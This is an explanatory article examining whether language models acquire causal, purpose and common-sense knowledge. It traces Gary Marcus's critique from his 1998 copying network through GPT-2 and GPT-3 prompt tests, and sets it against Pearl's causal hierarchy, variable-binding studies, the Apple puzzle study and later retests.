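# Do language models learn causes, purposes and common sense? The evidence and Gary Marcus's critique

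## What is in dispute: causes, purposes and common sense in models trained on text

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. They write fluently about why bridges fall and what happens to ice cream on a hot day, although nobody built theories of these things into them. Some researchers think that learning to predict text well enough brings with it a working knowledge of the world the text describes. Others, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who was making this argument about neural networks long before ChatGPT existed, think such training yields mostly a record of which words go together. In their view, dependable knowledge of causes, purposes and everyday facts needs explicit symbols and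 internal models of the world.

### How a language model learns

A neural network consists of simple numerical units joined by connections, whose strengths are called weights. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. To train the network, developers collect an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. At each position in the text, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives the example of "The quick brown fox". The model should give "jumps" a higher probability than any other token in a vocabulary of 32,000, and then do the same for "over" at the next position.

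The quantity that training pushes down is the loss. For a text of T tokens it is

L = −(1/T) × Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t and the bar means "given". If the model gave "jumps" a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6, and at certainty nothing. Researchers often quote perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss: a perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

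The loss depends only on the probabilities, not on how the network computes them. For example, the next word after "She left the ice cube in the sun, and an hour later it had" is probably "melted". A network could predict this using something like knowledge of heat and ice, or because "ice", "sun" and "melted" often appear near one another. Both methods get the same score on this sentence, and much of the dispute is about which of them training favours, and how often.

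Instruction training and reinforcement learning usually follow. In instruction training, developers continue with the same loss on a much smaller and better collection of text, typically requests with good replies. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts at a problem, a program grades them, often by checking only the final answer, and the algorithm makes the better attempts more probable. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, largely in this way, to write out intermediate steps before it answers. A recent example is MAI-Thinking-1, whose reinforcement learning ran for many thousands of steps (Microsoft AI, 2026).

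There is good reason to expect reinforcement learning to add something new, because ordinary text leaves so much out. A web page may state a mathematics problem and its answer but skip the derivation, as *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) points out. A model that imitates such pages has no working to imitate, whereas a reward can reinforce any working that leads to the right answer. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) gives a clear small-scale example using parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 50 ones and zeros contains an odd or even number of ones. Changing any single digit flips the answer, so a rough impression of the string is useless. Next-token training followed by reinforcement learning did better than next-token training alone. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) cites three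 studies as evidence that instruction-style training tends towards surface memorisation and reinforcement learning towards wider generalisation, though the paper itself proposes more reinforcement learning.

### Three kinds of knowledge

Causal knowledge is knowledge of what would change if something else were different, rather than of what occurs together. A barometer falls before a storm, but someone with causal knowledge also understands that pushing the needle down by hand will not bring rain.

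Purpose knowledge is knowing what an object, action or request is for, and what must be true to achieve that purpose. An umbrella, for example, is for keeping off rain, so it has to be open and with the person in the rain.

Common-sense knowledge is the everyday knowledge of objects, people, space and time that adults share and rarely state. In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) repeats a question from an earlier review he wrote with the computer scientist Ernest Davis: if you stick a pin into a carrot, does the hole appear in the carrot or in the pin? Almost everyone knows the answer, though hardly anyone has read it.

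Causal knowledge, knowledge of purposes and common sense overlap. The carrot question is partly causal, and a person who knows what an umbrella is for also knows something about what it does to rain. But a model can fail at one without failing at the others, and only causal knowledge has a well-developed mathematical theory.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Most of that mathematics comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who won the Turing Award in 2011. His 2018 paper *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* sorts questions into three levels.

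- **Association**, written P(y | x): how probable is y, given that we observe x? What does a symptom tell me about a disease?
- **Intervention**, written P(y | do(x)): how probable is y if we set x ourselves, from outside? If I take aspirin, will my headache go?
- **Counterfactual**, written P(yₓ | x′, y′): given that x′ and y′ actually happened, how probable is it that y would have happened had x been the case? Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?

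A question at one level needs information from that level or a higher one. Observation alone, however much there is, can't answer a question about intervention. An experiment can't settle a counterfactual on its own, because nobody can see how the same patient would have fared both with and without the treatment.

A numerical example helps show the difference between observing and intervening. Marcus uses children's height and vocabulary, which both increase with age, though growing taller does not teach a child words. Suppose, with invented figures, that a school has 100 five-year-olds and 100 eight-year-olds, that "tall" means over 120 centimetres, and that a test sorts vocabularies into large and small.

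| Age | Height | Children | Of these, with a large vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Short | 90 | 18 |
| 5 | Tall | 10 | 2 |
| 8 | Short | 10 | 8 |
| 8 | Tall | 90 | 72 |

Of 100 tall children, 74 have a large vocabulary, so P(large | tall) = 0.74. Of 100 short children, 26 do, so P(large | short) = 0.26. Height is therefore a good clue for guessing a child's vocabulary.

Now imagine a drug that makes every child in the school tall overnight. The five-year-olds are still five, and 20% of them have a large vocabulary, as before. The eight-year-olds stay at 80%. Hence P(large | do(tall)) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. A drug that made everyone short would give 0.5 as well, so the effect of height on vocabulary is zero. With z standing for age, the two calculations differ in a single term:

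P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) × P(z | x)

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) × P(z)

When we observe that a child is tall, we weight the age groups by their shares among tall children, where there are nine eight-year-olds for every five-year-old, but when we intervene on height, we weight them by their shares in the whole school.

This correction is right only if age is the common cause, and the table contains no evidence of that. The same counts could come from a charity that draws lots and sends picture books to 100 of 200 families, where the books matter only because they get parents to read aloud. "Received books" then replaces "tall", and "parents read aloud daily" replaces "aged eight". In this case the difference between 0.74 with books and 0.26 without them is the true effect of sending them, and anyone who corrected for reading aloud would wrongly conclude that the books did nothing. Telling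 the two cases apart requires knowing how the figures came about. Pearl expresses that knowledge as a structural causal model, a set of variables with an equation for how each arises from its causes.

Answering counterfactual questions requires the same kind of model. For example, would a tall eight-year-old with a large vocabulary still have it if she had been short? If height doesn't affect vocabulary, the answer is yes. An eight-year-old chosen at random has only an 80% chance of a large vocabulary, but we already know that this girl has one.

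### Where the parties stand

In 2018 Pearl argued that the neural networks of the day were stuck at the level of association, because a system that optimises some property of the data it observes stays at that level however much data it has. He told Quanta Magazine, in *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), that the achievements of deep learning (training many-layered neural networks) "amount to just fitting a curve to data". He added that he was impressed by how many problems curve fitting had solved.

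That argument fits a language model less well than a network that learns from a table of heights and test scores, because people write about causes. A corpus contains sentences such as "older children know more words", and doctors' accounts of their experiments, and a network can learn these like any other text. In an interview with Mackenzie (2023), *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Pearl agreed that the restrictions no longer hold in their old form, since text may carry information from the two upper levels. Later, in The Peterman Post's *Turing Award Winner*, he said that language models do not break the rule, because their training text is already full of other people's models of the world. Given raw patient records and no articles, he argued, they would have the same difficulty as anyone else. The two statements are compatible, and both shift the question from whether causal answers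 are possible to where the answers come from.

Reinforcement learning complicates this because a system that acts and gets results comes closer to intervening. Pearl placed it at "level one and three-fourths". A chess program can learn that one move wins more often than another, but on his account it can infer nothing about a move it has never tried, or about two moves in combination. For a language model, the "move" is usually a piece of text and the result is a grade, which is quite different from giving a patient aspirin and observing the effect.

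Marcus takes a broader view of what is missing. He wrote that deep learning picks up complex correlations "with no inherent representation of causality", and quoted his own 2012 complaint that such methods were far from integrating knowledge of what objects are for. His remedy has two parts. The first is to combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, which is computation with explicit variables and rules that apply to any value of a variable, as f = ma does for any mass. The second is a world model, an internal representation of the state of some part of the world and how it changes, which a system can use to predict or plan.

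Others disagree with both views and expect scale and further training to supply the knowledge. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, takes this position in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. Progress in prediction has recently sped up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models, each scored on the same unseen sample of the company's own code. The loss, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, some seven times faster. But average loss on code is weak evidence of what models know about everyday things such as carrots and umbrellas, and it can fall a long way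 while errors on rare cases remain.

Better prediction explains only part of the recent gains. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov looked at reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with equally good next-token prediction, scores on a general index of capability still rose about half as fast as they did for the best such models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading companies' closed models. If it does, later training accounts for a good part of the gains, and this camp is relying on more than scale.

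### Three questions about what a model knows

People who argue about whether a language model "knows" something are often answering different questions. Some are asking whether it gives the right answer, others whether it does so reliably in unfamiliar cases, and others whether it has an internal representation that produces the answer.

In 2023 Pearl tested ChatGPT with a puzzle about causes. On a captain's signal, two soldiers shoot a prisoner, who dies. Would he have lived if the first soldier had held his fire? After some false starts and a good deal of prompting, ChatGPT correctly explained that the second soldier's shot would have killed him anyway, and Pearl graded the answer A+. But the puzzle comes from *The Book of Why*, which Pearl and Mackenzie had published five years earlier, and the training text may well have included discussions of it. That makes it hard to tell whether ChatGPT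 reasoned about causes or drew on an answer it had seen. Researchers use the term "contamination" for the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data.

Testing reliability requires other evidence. One method is to change a small detail that reverses the answer, for instance by leaving the second soldier's rifle unloaded, and see whether the model's answer changes too. Researchers call two such versions a minimal pair. Another method is to test the model outside its training distribution, the range of cases from which its training data came. Pearl predicted that ChatGPT would fail such a test, and would need prompting from scratch on a problem about inoculations with the same causal structure. He offered this judgement in conversation and reported no systematic trial. Reliability has since become central for Marcus too. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which appeared in September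 2026, built symbolic models of unfamiliar games. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) took this as vindication of his case for such models, and called the robustness of the ability "THE key question".

Even perfect answers don't show how a system produces them. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) separates three possibilities, following the philosopher Martin Davies. A system may merely conform to a rule, meaning that its outputs match what the rule predicts. It may have explicit knowledge, like Cyc, a program whose engineers wrote facts and rules into a database. Or it may have tacit knowledge, where no rule is written down but an identifiable structure inside the system produces the behaviour the rule describes. In Budding's example, a network that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs conforms equally well to the rules "pointy ears mean cat" and "slit pupils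 mean cat". Testing it on a picture of a floppy-eared animal with slit pupils would show which rule better describes its behaviour, but not whether any structure inside the network corresponds to that rule.

The distinction matters in practice because a model with the wrong structure can give right answers for a long time. Budding describes an image classifier that recognised horses very well. In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues found that for some pictures it relied on a watermark that appeared on all the horse photographs in the collection. The test pictures came from the same collection, so this reliance did not lower the classifier's measured accuracy.

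Researchers have to intervene inside the network to examine the structure itself. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues did this with the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They located weights that seemed to encode the association and changed them to place the tower in Berlin. The model then gave walking directions to the tower that passed the Brandenburg Gate. Budding considers this preliminary evidence of tacit knowledge, because one internal change also altered related answers that nobody had edited. But the edit concerned a single stored fact about a place, and a representation of how one thing causes another would have to support much more.

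## Marcus's argument and the network that could copy only even numbers

Marcus first made his case with networks far smaller than any language model. In the 1990s many psychologists hoped that neural networks with no explicit rules could explain how people learn language. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) looked for a task that people find trivial but such networks could not learn, and he chose copying.

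### Why 15 became 14

His network had ten input units, a middle layer of ten "hidden" units and ten output units. A number went in as ten binary digits, one per input unit, and the correct output was the same ten digits. After training on all 1,024 possible numbers, the network copied them correctly. Marcus then trained it on even numbers only. An even number in binary always ends in 0, so the last input unit was off in every training example. Given an odd number, this network copied every digit except the last, which it left at 0. In the four-digit version he later used to explain the result, 15 (1111 in binary) comes out as 14 (1110). Changing the number of hidden units, the number of layers, the learning rate or the order of the examples made no difference. Marcus also put the problem to adults informally, and they consistently gave the exact copy.

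The reason lies in the rule that adjusts each weight:

Δw = −η · δ · x

Here x is the activity of the unit the connection comes from, δ is the error signal at the unit it leads to, and η is the learning rate, a small positive number. For an output unit with activity y and target t, δ = (y − t) × y × (1 − y). Suppose the last output is 0.6 when it should be 0. Then δ = 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144. If η = 0.1 and a hidden unit with activity 0.5 feeds the output, the weight between them changes by −0.0072. The target for this output is 0 in every training example, so training lowers the output until it stays near 0 whatever the input.

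For the last input unit, x is always 0 during training, so Δw is also 0, however large the error, and the unit's weights keep their random starting values. An odd number therefore switches on a unit with untrained weights, and the output unit it needs to activate has been trained to stay off.

The other nine digits can't help the last output learn, because its update contains no term for whether the other outputs were correct. Marcus (2003) concedes in *Relations between Variables* that the outputs share the hidden layer, but the last output still has to learn its own connections to that layer from its own examples.

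Marcus also tested whether the network failed only because its last input had never been on during training, which gave it no chance to learn what that input stood for. He used a network with an extra input that switched it between copying a number and inverting it (turning each 1 into a 0 and each 0 into a 1). He trained it to invert all 16 four-digit binary numbers, half of which end in 1, and then to copy only those ending in 0. It still failed to copy 1111.

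The last digit had been 0 in every example, so predicting another 0 was consistent with the data, and Marcus did not call the network's answer irrational. He objected that people draw a different conclusion, and that a theory of human learning has to explain why.

Marcus bases his general claim on what he calls the training space. An input is inside this space if each of its feature values occurred somewhere in training, even if the combination is new, and outside it otherwise. Even numbers that the network has not seen are therefore inside the space, while all odd numbers are outside it. He found the same failure in a network that predicted the next word and had one unit for each word. After training on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", it could not complete "a blicket is a …" with "blicket". He argued that training the network on 999 words would not help it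 with the thousandth.

### The 2018 and 2020 papers

Twenty years later, in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, Marcus treated many weaknesses of much larger networks as extensions of this one problem. The networks did well on inputs close to their training data and began to fail on inputs further from it. Three of his ten concerns directly involve knowledge of the world.

Marcus argued that readers infer far more than a text states. "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary" use the same words but support different conclusions about who is leaving whom. Deep learning, he wrote, "thus far has struggled with open-ended inference", and did best when the passage contained the answer. He also objected that developers made little use of prior knowledge. For example, a network that predicted whether towers of blocks would fall had to approximate the physics from pixels,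 though its developers could have included Newton's laws. He doubted that any training set would teach a system what to do about a rope caught in a bicycle's spokes.

Marcus headed his discussion of causation with the claim that deep learning "thus far cannot inherently distinguish causation from correlation". "Thus far" limits the claim to the systems of the time. "Inherently" limits it to what the design supplies, since a network with no component reserved for causes might still learn to represent some of them. Under the heading, he wrote only that a network "less easily" represents how growing up explains both height and vocabulary. A later model that answers causal questions well would therefore contradict neither statement. It would count more against his conclusion that deep learning had no general way to generalise outside the training space, and that human-level AI would need other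 kinds of solution.

In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) applied the argument to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before and that failed many of his everyday prompts. He called it "a model of word usage, not a model of ideas". On this view, the way people use the word "bottle" reflects some facts about bottles, but GPT-2 had learned only the usage. He argued that systems that do not reason over detailed, structured world models would "forever resemble GPT-2", getting some things right but remaining unreliable when circumstances differed from the training data.

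Part of Marcus's argument is a prediction about behaviour that anyone can check by running a model. He expected that more data and larger networks of the same kind would still give results too spotty to rely on in open-ended domains. In 2018 he had also written that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition.

Testing his claim about architecture requires looking inside the network. He made a "strong bet" that any robust system would contain some mechanism for binding variables to values, as when x stands for 3, and for operating on those variables once they are bound. Good behaviour can't refute this, because a network might succeed by binding variables in a way nobody had noticed. Marcus wrote that if the parts of a successful network turned out to correspond to symbol manipulation, it would be a victory for both neural networks and symbols, and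 that if none of them did, it would be a defeat for symbols.

Marcus's recommendation to combine neural networks with symbol manipulation doesn't follow from the bet alone, because ordinary training might produce variable binding without anyone designing it.

### Sharing weights across positions

The copying problem was easy to solve. In *Extrapolation in NLP*, Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018) repeated the test with five-digit numbers. A plain single-layer network had almost no error on even numbers and an error of 0.99 on odd ones. A convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position, reduced the error on odd numbers to 0.00003.

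The simplest case shows why. Suppose that each output digit depends only on the input digit in the same place, and that all five places share one weight w. The update then adds up contributions from every position:

Δw = −η × (δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + δ₃x₃ + δ₄x₄ + δ₅x₅)

The last term is still always 0, but the other four push w towards 1, and the last position uses the same w. The network can now copy odd numbers even though its training included none.

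Marcus had already granted that convolution solves this class of problem, but he denied that the solution was general. He had a point, because the designer has supplied the crucial assumption that all positions work alike. Another solution that Mitchell and colleagues tried shows how much depends on such choices. They kept a plain network but encoded the digit 1 as the number 0 and the digit 0 as the number 1. The last input was then active throughout training, so training could adjust its weights, and the problem disappeared. They called this "a cheap hack" because it stops working once the training data contain more than one fixed digit.

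Many readers dismissed the task as a trick. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) gives some reason to sympathise with them: networks usually learn to associate things of different kinds, such as images and category names, where there is no copying rule to find. But Mitchell and colleagues found a similar failure in ordinary language. A network that judged whether two sentences contradicted each other recognised 86% of the contradictions in its test set, but only 78% when the researchers swapped the two sentences, even though the order doesn't affect whether they contradict each other. A version with this symmetry built in scored about 85% either way.

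Transformers, the design behind GPT-2 and nearly all later language models, also use the same weights at every position in the text. Through a mechanism called attention, each position takes in information from other positions, in amounts that depend on what those positions contain. The parts that do this, called attention heads, can pick out an earlier "blicket" and pass it forward to where it belongs in the sentence. A transformer still might not give the human answer, because it also receives information about position and could learn from even numbers alone that the last digit is always 0.

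*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) compares mathematically how transformers and plain fully connected networks handle symbols that never appeared in training. In one task, the input is a short program that gives one variable the value 1 and another the value −1, then prints one of them. The test programs use new variable names. Fully connected networks fail at such tasks however many examples they get, which the researchers offer as support for Marcus's 1998 criticism. Transformers succeed if the examples are numerous and varied enough. The proof that they succeed covers an idealised transformer with one very wide layer, of which only the final weights are trained, but experiments with ordinary transformers supported the same conclusion.

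The one exception was tasks whose answer was itself a symbol absent from training. Large transformers failed even at copying such a symbol, a problem very close to Marcus's original one. Boix-Adserà and colleagues fixed this by adding one trainable number to each attention head, which makes copying easy to learn.

The exception rarely matters for language models in practice, because the model's software splits an unfamiliar word into fragments, called tokens, that are already in its vocabulary, instead of giving the word a new unit. The word is then a new combination of existing tokens, which puts it inside the training space by Marcus's definition. Marcus had allowed for something like this in reading, where he thought researchers might find a way to represent every readable word within a space that a network could be trained on.

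### New words and new combinations

In 2018 Marcus defined a "schmister" as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. A person who hears this can tell at once whether she has a schmister, and can infer that her parents probably don't.

His claim that deep learning had no mechanism for learning from such definitions was soon out of date. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-3 invented words with definitions and asked for a sentence using each one. GPT-3 was given a definition of "screeg", to swing a sword at something, and wrote a sentence with the verb in the past tense. The paper gave a few examples but did not measure a success rate, and using a word in a sentence is easier than drawing inferences from its definition. Current models can almost certainly do both with "schmister". It is less clear how reliably they can combine several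 new words according to new rules.

In 2017 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported that the recurrent networks then in use failed badly when a task required systematic recombination, and Marcus cited the result in support of his argument. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they tried again with a transformer and a made-up language. In this language, "lug" stands for a blue circle, "zup" stands for a yellow one, and "lug fep" produces three blue circles. Anyone who works out that "fep" means "three times" can tell that "zup fep" produces three yellow circles without having seen that combination before. The 25 people in the study answered about 81% of such items correctly.

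Lake and Baroni trained their transformer on a long series of small languages and changed what the words meant in each one. Memorising that "dax" meant red was useless, because it would mean something else in the next language. The transformer became about as accurate as the people, and its mistakes resembled theirs. GPT-4, without this special training, failed between 42% and 86% of the time, depending on how the researchers presented the task.

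This is a serious counterexample to the idea that systematic generalisation requires built-in symbols, since the network was a standard transformer. It is weaker evidence about language models in general, because the network was trained on exactly this kind of puzzle and failed completely when the answer had to be longer than those in its training. GPT-4's score is for a model from 2023.

### Variables that nobody built in

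Researchers have since looked inside networks for the variable binding that Marcus bet on. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) examined patterns such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first, and ABB, where it repeats the second. In pretrained language models, some attention heads converted the tokens into something like the variables A and B, and the result was the same whichever tokens filled the pattern. Marcus and his colleagues had used the same two patterns in 1999 to argue that seven-month-old infants learn abstract rules.

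Small networks trained from scratch show more clearly how this develops. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer on short programs in which one variable may take its value from another, in chains of up to four steps. The transformer guessed at first, then relied on a crude rule that favoured the earliest assignments, and only later developed a mechanism that followed the chain. Anyone judging the design by its accuracy in the middle phase would have been misled about what it could eventually learn.

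Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, asked whether the design or the training data mattered more. They trained networks on ABA and ABB patterns, then replaced the internal representation of A with that of B and counted how often the answer switched to the one the other rule would give. The answer almost never switched with 200 training examples, but it always did with 100,000 or more. With a vocabulary of only 100 tokens, raising the number of rules in training from 2 to 10 increased the switching rate from 5% to 95%. As in Lake and Baroni's experiment, variety seems to matter because it makes shortcuts based on particular tokens less useful.

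Changing the design mattered much less. A transformer without weight sharing across positions still reached 100%, and Li and Webb found the same signs of symbolic computation in plain multilayer networks, the broad type that Marcus criticised in 1998. These results are compatible with the proof by Boix-Adserà and colleagues, because that proof concerns symbols that never occur in training. The tokens in Li and Webb's tests had occurred in training, though in some tests only in the opposite role.

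Marcus's view that variable binding is important looks more plausible than it did in 2020, though there now seems to be less reason to build it in by hand. However, the experiments use very simple patterns, and a network that can bind A and B may still have no useful representation of what happens when a bottle breaks.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero, even when the prompt included a method for solving the puzzle. Marcus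 took this as confirmation of the argument he had made since 1998. He pointed out that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already unreliable at seven discs, which take 127 moves, and almost never managed eight, which take 255.

Critics objected to the study's design. Alex Lawsen noted in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the models had to write out every move, and that the list for a tall tower could exceed their maximum answer length. When asked instead for a program that would print the moves, models did well on a tower of 15 discs. Some of the river-crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat, had no solution, yet the study marked the models as failing them. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated both tests and partly supported both the study and its critics. Models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when the puzzles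 were solvable, but they still went wrong on towers of around eight discs, even when they could work in shorter stages.

Those models do fail at eight discs, but Marcus's 1998 argument doesn't explain why. That argument concerned an input unit that had never been active, and an eighth disc isn't like that. A simpler explanation may be that small errors add up over a long solution. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete the 127 moves for seven discs without a mistake about 28% of the time, and the 255 moves for eight discs only about 8% of the time.

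## Everyday prompts put to GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the reruns on later models

In January 2020 Marcus turned from small networks to GPT-2, which he tested by having it continue descriptions of everyday situations. GPT-2 had not been trained to follow instructions and only continued text, so most of his prompts were unfinished sentences that took some knowledge of the world to complete sensibly.

Marcus's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* begins with a success. GPT-2 completed "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek", and it did equally well with Rome, Rio de Janeiro and Shanghai. Of five smaller places, it got only Figueres, in Spain, right. It gave Creole for Mykonos and English for Hamburg. When a prompt put two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. For four plates with one cookie on each, it gave 24 cookies. When the prompt stated that everyone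 in Springfield loves Susan and that Peter lives in Springfield, one continuation said that Peter hadn't known Susan was a ghost. The answers also changed from one trial to the next. For a man from Delphi, which the prompt placed in Greece, GPT-2 gave Greek, then Latin, then "Coptic Arabic".

Marcus argued that predicting that a number comes next is different from working out how many trophies are on the table. He called GPT-2's knowledge "superficial and unreliable" and thought it was time to consider investing in other approaches.

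### Grape juice, dry cleaning and 157 runs

GPT-3 followed in May 2020, with 175 billion adjustable weights compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. OpenAI did not give Marcus and Ernest Davis access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts that August. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists all 157 runs and grades each as a success (a reasonable continuation), a failure (a clearly unreasonable one) or flawed (something in between). Summers-Stay ran most of the roughly 80 different prompts at both temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable next token, and temperature 0.7, where it draws tokens at random, favouring the probable ones.

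In one prompt, you pour yourself some cranberry juice and absent-mindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks fine, you have a cold and can't smell it, and you are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead." The story does sound like a poisoning, since there is little reason to mention the cold unless something is wrong with the drink. But Marcus and Davis had also run the story with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant. At temperature 0, the drinker ended up in hospital in those three versions and died in the grape juice version. A model that kept track of what the liquids do to people would not have treated grape juice as a poison, so the grade seems fair. The four versions together are better evidence than any one of them.

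GPT-3 got the grape juice prompt right when Marcus and Davis reworded it. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, their article for MIT Technology Review, they added an introduction explaining that some mixtures were dangerous and others fine, and offered two possible answers. GPT-3 chose "safe". Marcus and Davis gave this little weight because nobody can know in advance which wording will work. That is a good argument that GPT-3 is unreliable, but weaker support for their stronger claim that it learns correlations between words "and nothing more". The right answer is also weak evidence for GPT-3's defenders, since a guess between two options is right half the time and they don't report what the same wording produced for bleach.

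The dry-cleaning prompt is harder to grade. The narrator dropped some clothes off yesterday, hasn't collected them, and asks where they are. GPT-3 continued: "I have a lot of clothes." Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure to track where objects are, a problem Marcus had already reported with GPT-2. The answer is useless, but questions in stories and blog posts often go unanswered, and GPT-3 had learned to continue such texts. Its reply is therefore weak evidence of whether it could have located the clothes.

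Marcus and Davis wrote the prompts and graded the answers themselves, and some grades were harsh. They failed an answer in which a diner without a spoon had to share a neighbour's, because nobody does that in a restaurant. Other grades were lenient. They marked an answer in which a hungry cat thought of going to the market to buy food as only flawed, and they did not penalise GPT-3 for often repeating the prompt.

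GPT-3 succeeded on 71 prompts, failed on 70 and gave flawed answers to 16. Marcus and Davis called these totals "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be difficult and had first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped the prompts that the game continued sensibly and kept no record of them. The 45% success rate therefore does not estimate how well GPT-3 would do on everyday questions in general. Marcus and Davis firmly discouraged anyone from using the set to measure progress.

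### Scott Alexander's retest

Early users, including the pseudonymous writer Gwern, found that GPT-3 could handle the GPT-2 prompts they tried, though sometimes only with help. One user had GPT-3 answer the questions as a character called Stephen Hawking, who said that three plates with one cookie each made eight cookies. GPT-3 then also wrote the questioner's next line, which politely corrected the answer to three.

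The argument became public in June 2022, when the blogger Scott Alexander, in *My Bet*, tried Marcus's prompts on the then-current version of GPT-3. He judged that it got between five and seven right out of nine that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly the answers were graded. He blamed some of the remaining failures on the prompts. GPT-3 still described people from Trenton, New Jersey, as speaking fluent Spanish, but Americans rarely tell each other that they speak fluent English, so someone who mentions being fluent probably means another language. When Alexander instead prompted it for the most likely first language of a person from Trenton, GPT-3 supplied "English".

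He then took the six failures from the Technology Review article. Davis and Marcus reran them about a day later, with slightly different wording in one case.

| Prompt | GPT-3 in 2020 | Alexander's run, 2022 | Davis and Marcus's run, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grape juice in cranberry juice | The drinker dies | Sips it to check the taste: right | Won't taste great, but probably fine: flawed |
| Dining table wider than the doorway | Saw the door in half | Take off the table's legs: right | Turn the table: right |
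| Lawyer with a stained suit and a clean bathing suit | Wears the bathing suit to court | Inappropriate, but the court may be lenient: half right | The court may allow it in hot weather: wrong |
| Jack already has a top, so don't buy him one | Loses track of the advice | "He will like a bottom": wrong | Jack will make you buy him a top: wrong |
| Clothes at the dry cleaner's | "I have a lot of clothes" | At the dry cleaner's: right | At the dry cleaner's: right |
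| Lemonade stirred with a cigarette | Drifts off to a cremation business | Ash makes it bitter: right | Ash gets into it: right |

Alexander scored this 4.5 out of 6. Davis and Marcus objected that he had retested only failures, so he could find improvement but not decline. Their 2020 results give another reason to doubt his score. For the dining table and the cigarette, the original GPT-3 had produced an acceptable continuation at the other setting, so rerunning the old model might have fixed those too. If a model has an even chance of success on every prompt and only its failures are retested, about half of the retests will succeed even if the model hasn't changed.

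### The full rerun

In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) therefore ran all 80 prompts on the new version, once each, at temperature 0.7. They counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. The new model gave fewer bizarre answers and stayed on topic better, but on a strict scale they saw "only a slight improvement", from 45% to 50%.

That comparison has a problem, because the 45% combines both of the 2020 settings. Separating the published grades by setting gives a different picture.

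| Run | Successes | Failures | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020, temperature 0 | 48 of 82 (59%) | 29 | 5 |
| August 2020, temperature 0.7 | 23 of 75 (31%) | 41 | 11 |
| June 2022, temperature 0.7 | 40 of 80 (50%) | 32 | 8 |

At the same temperature, successes rose from 31% to 50%, which is more than a slight rise. The comparison is imperfect because Summers-Stay's random setting also penalised repeated words, and few of the arithmetic prompts had a random run in 2020. It is still fairer than the comparison Davis and Marcus made, and it favours Alexander.

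The strict scale may also have hidden some progress. One answer to the problem of eating soup without a spoon was to ask the waiter for one, or failing that for a fork or a straw. Davis and Marcus called the answer fine except for the fork, but marked it as a failure. Many failures were real, though. In one story, a family has to give up a dog because Katie is severely allergic to it. GPT-3 sensibly had a friend adopt the dog, but then added that the dog and Katie had been best friends ever since.

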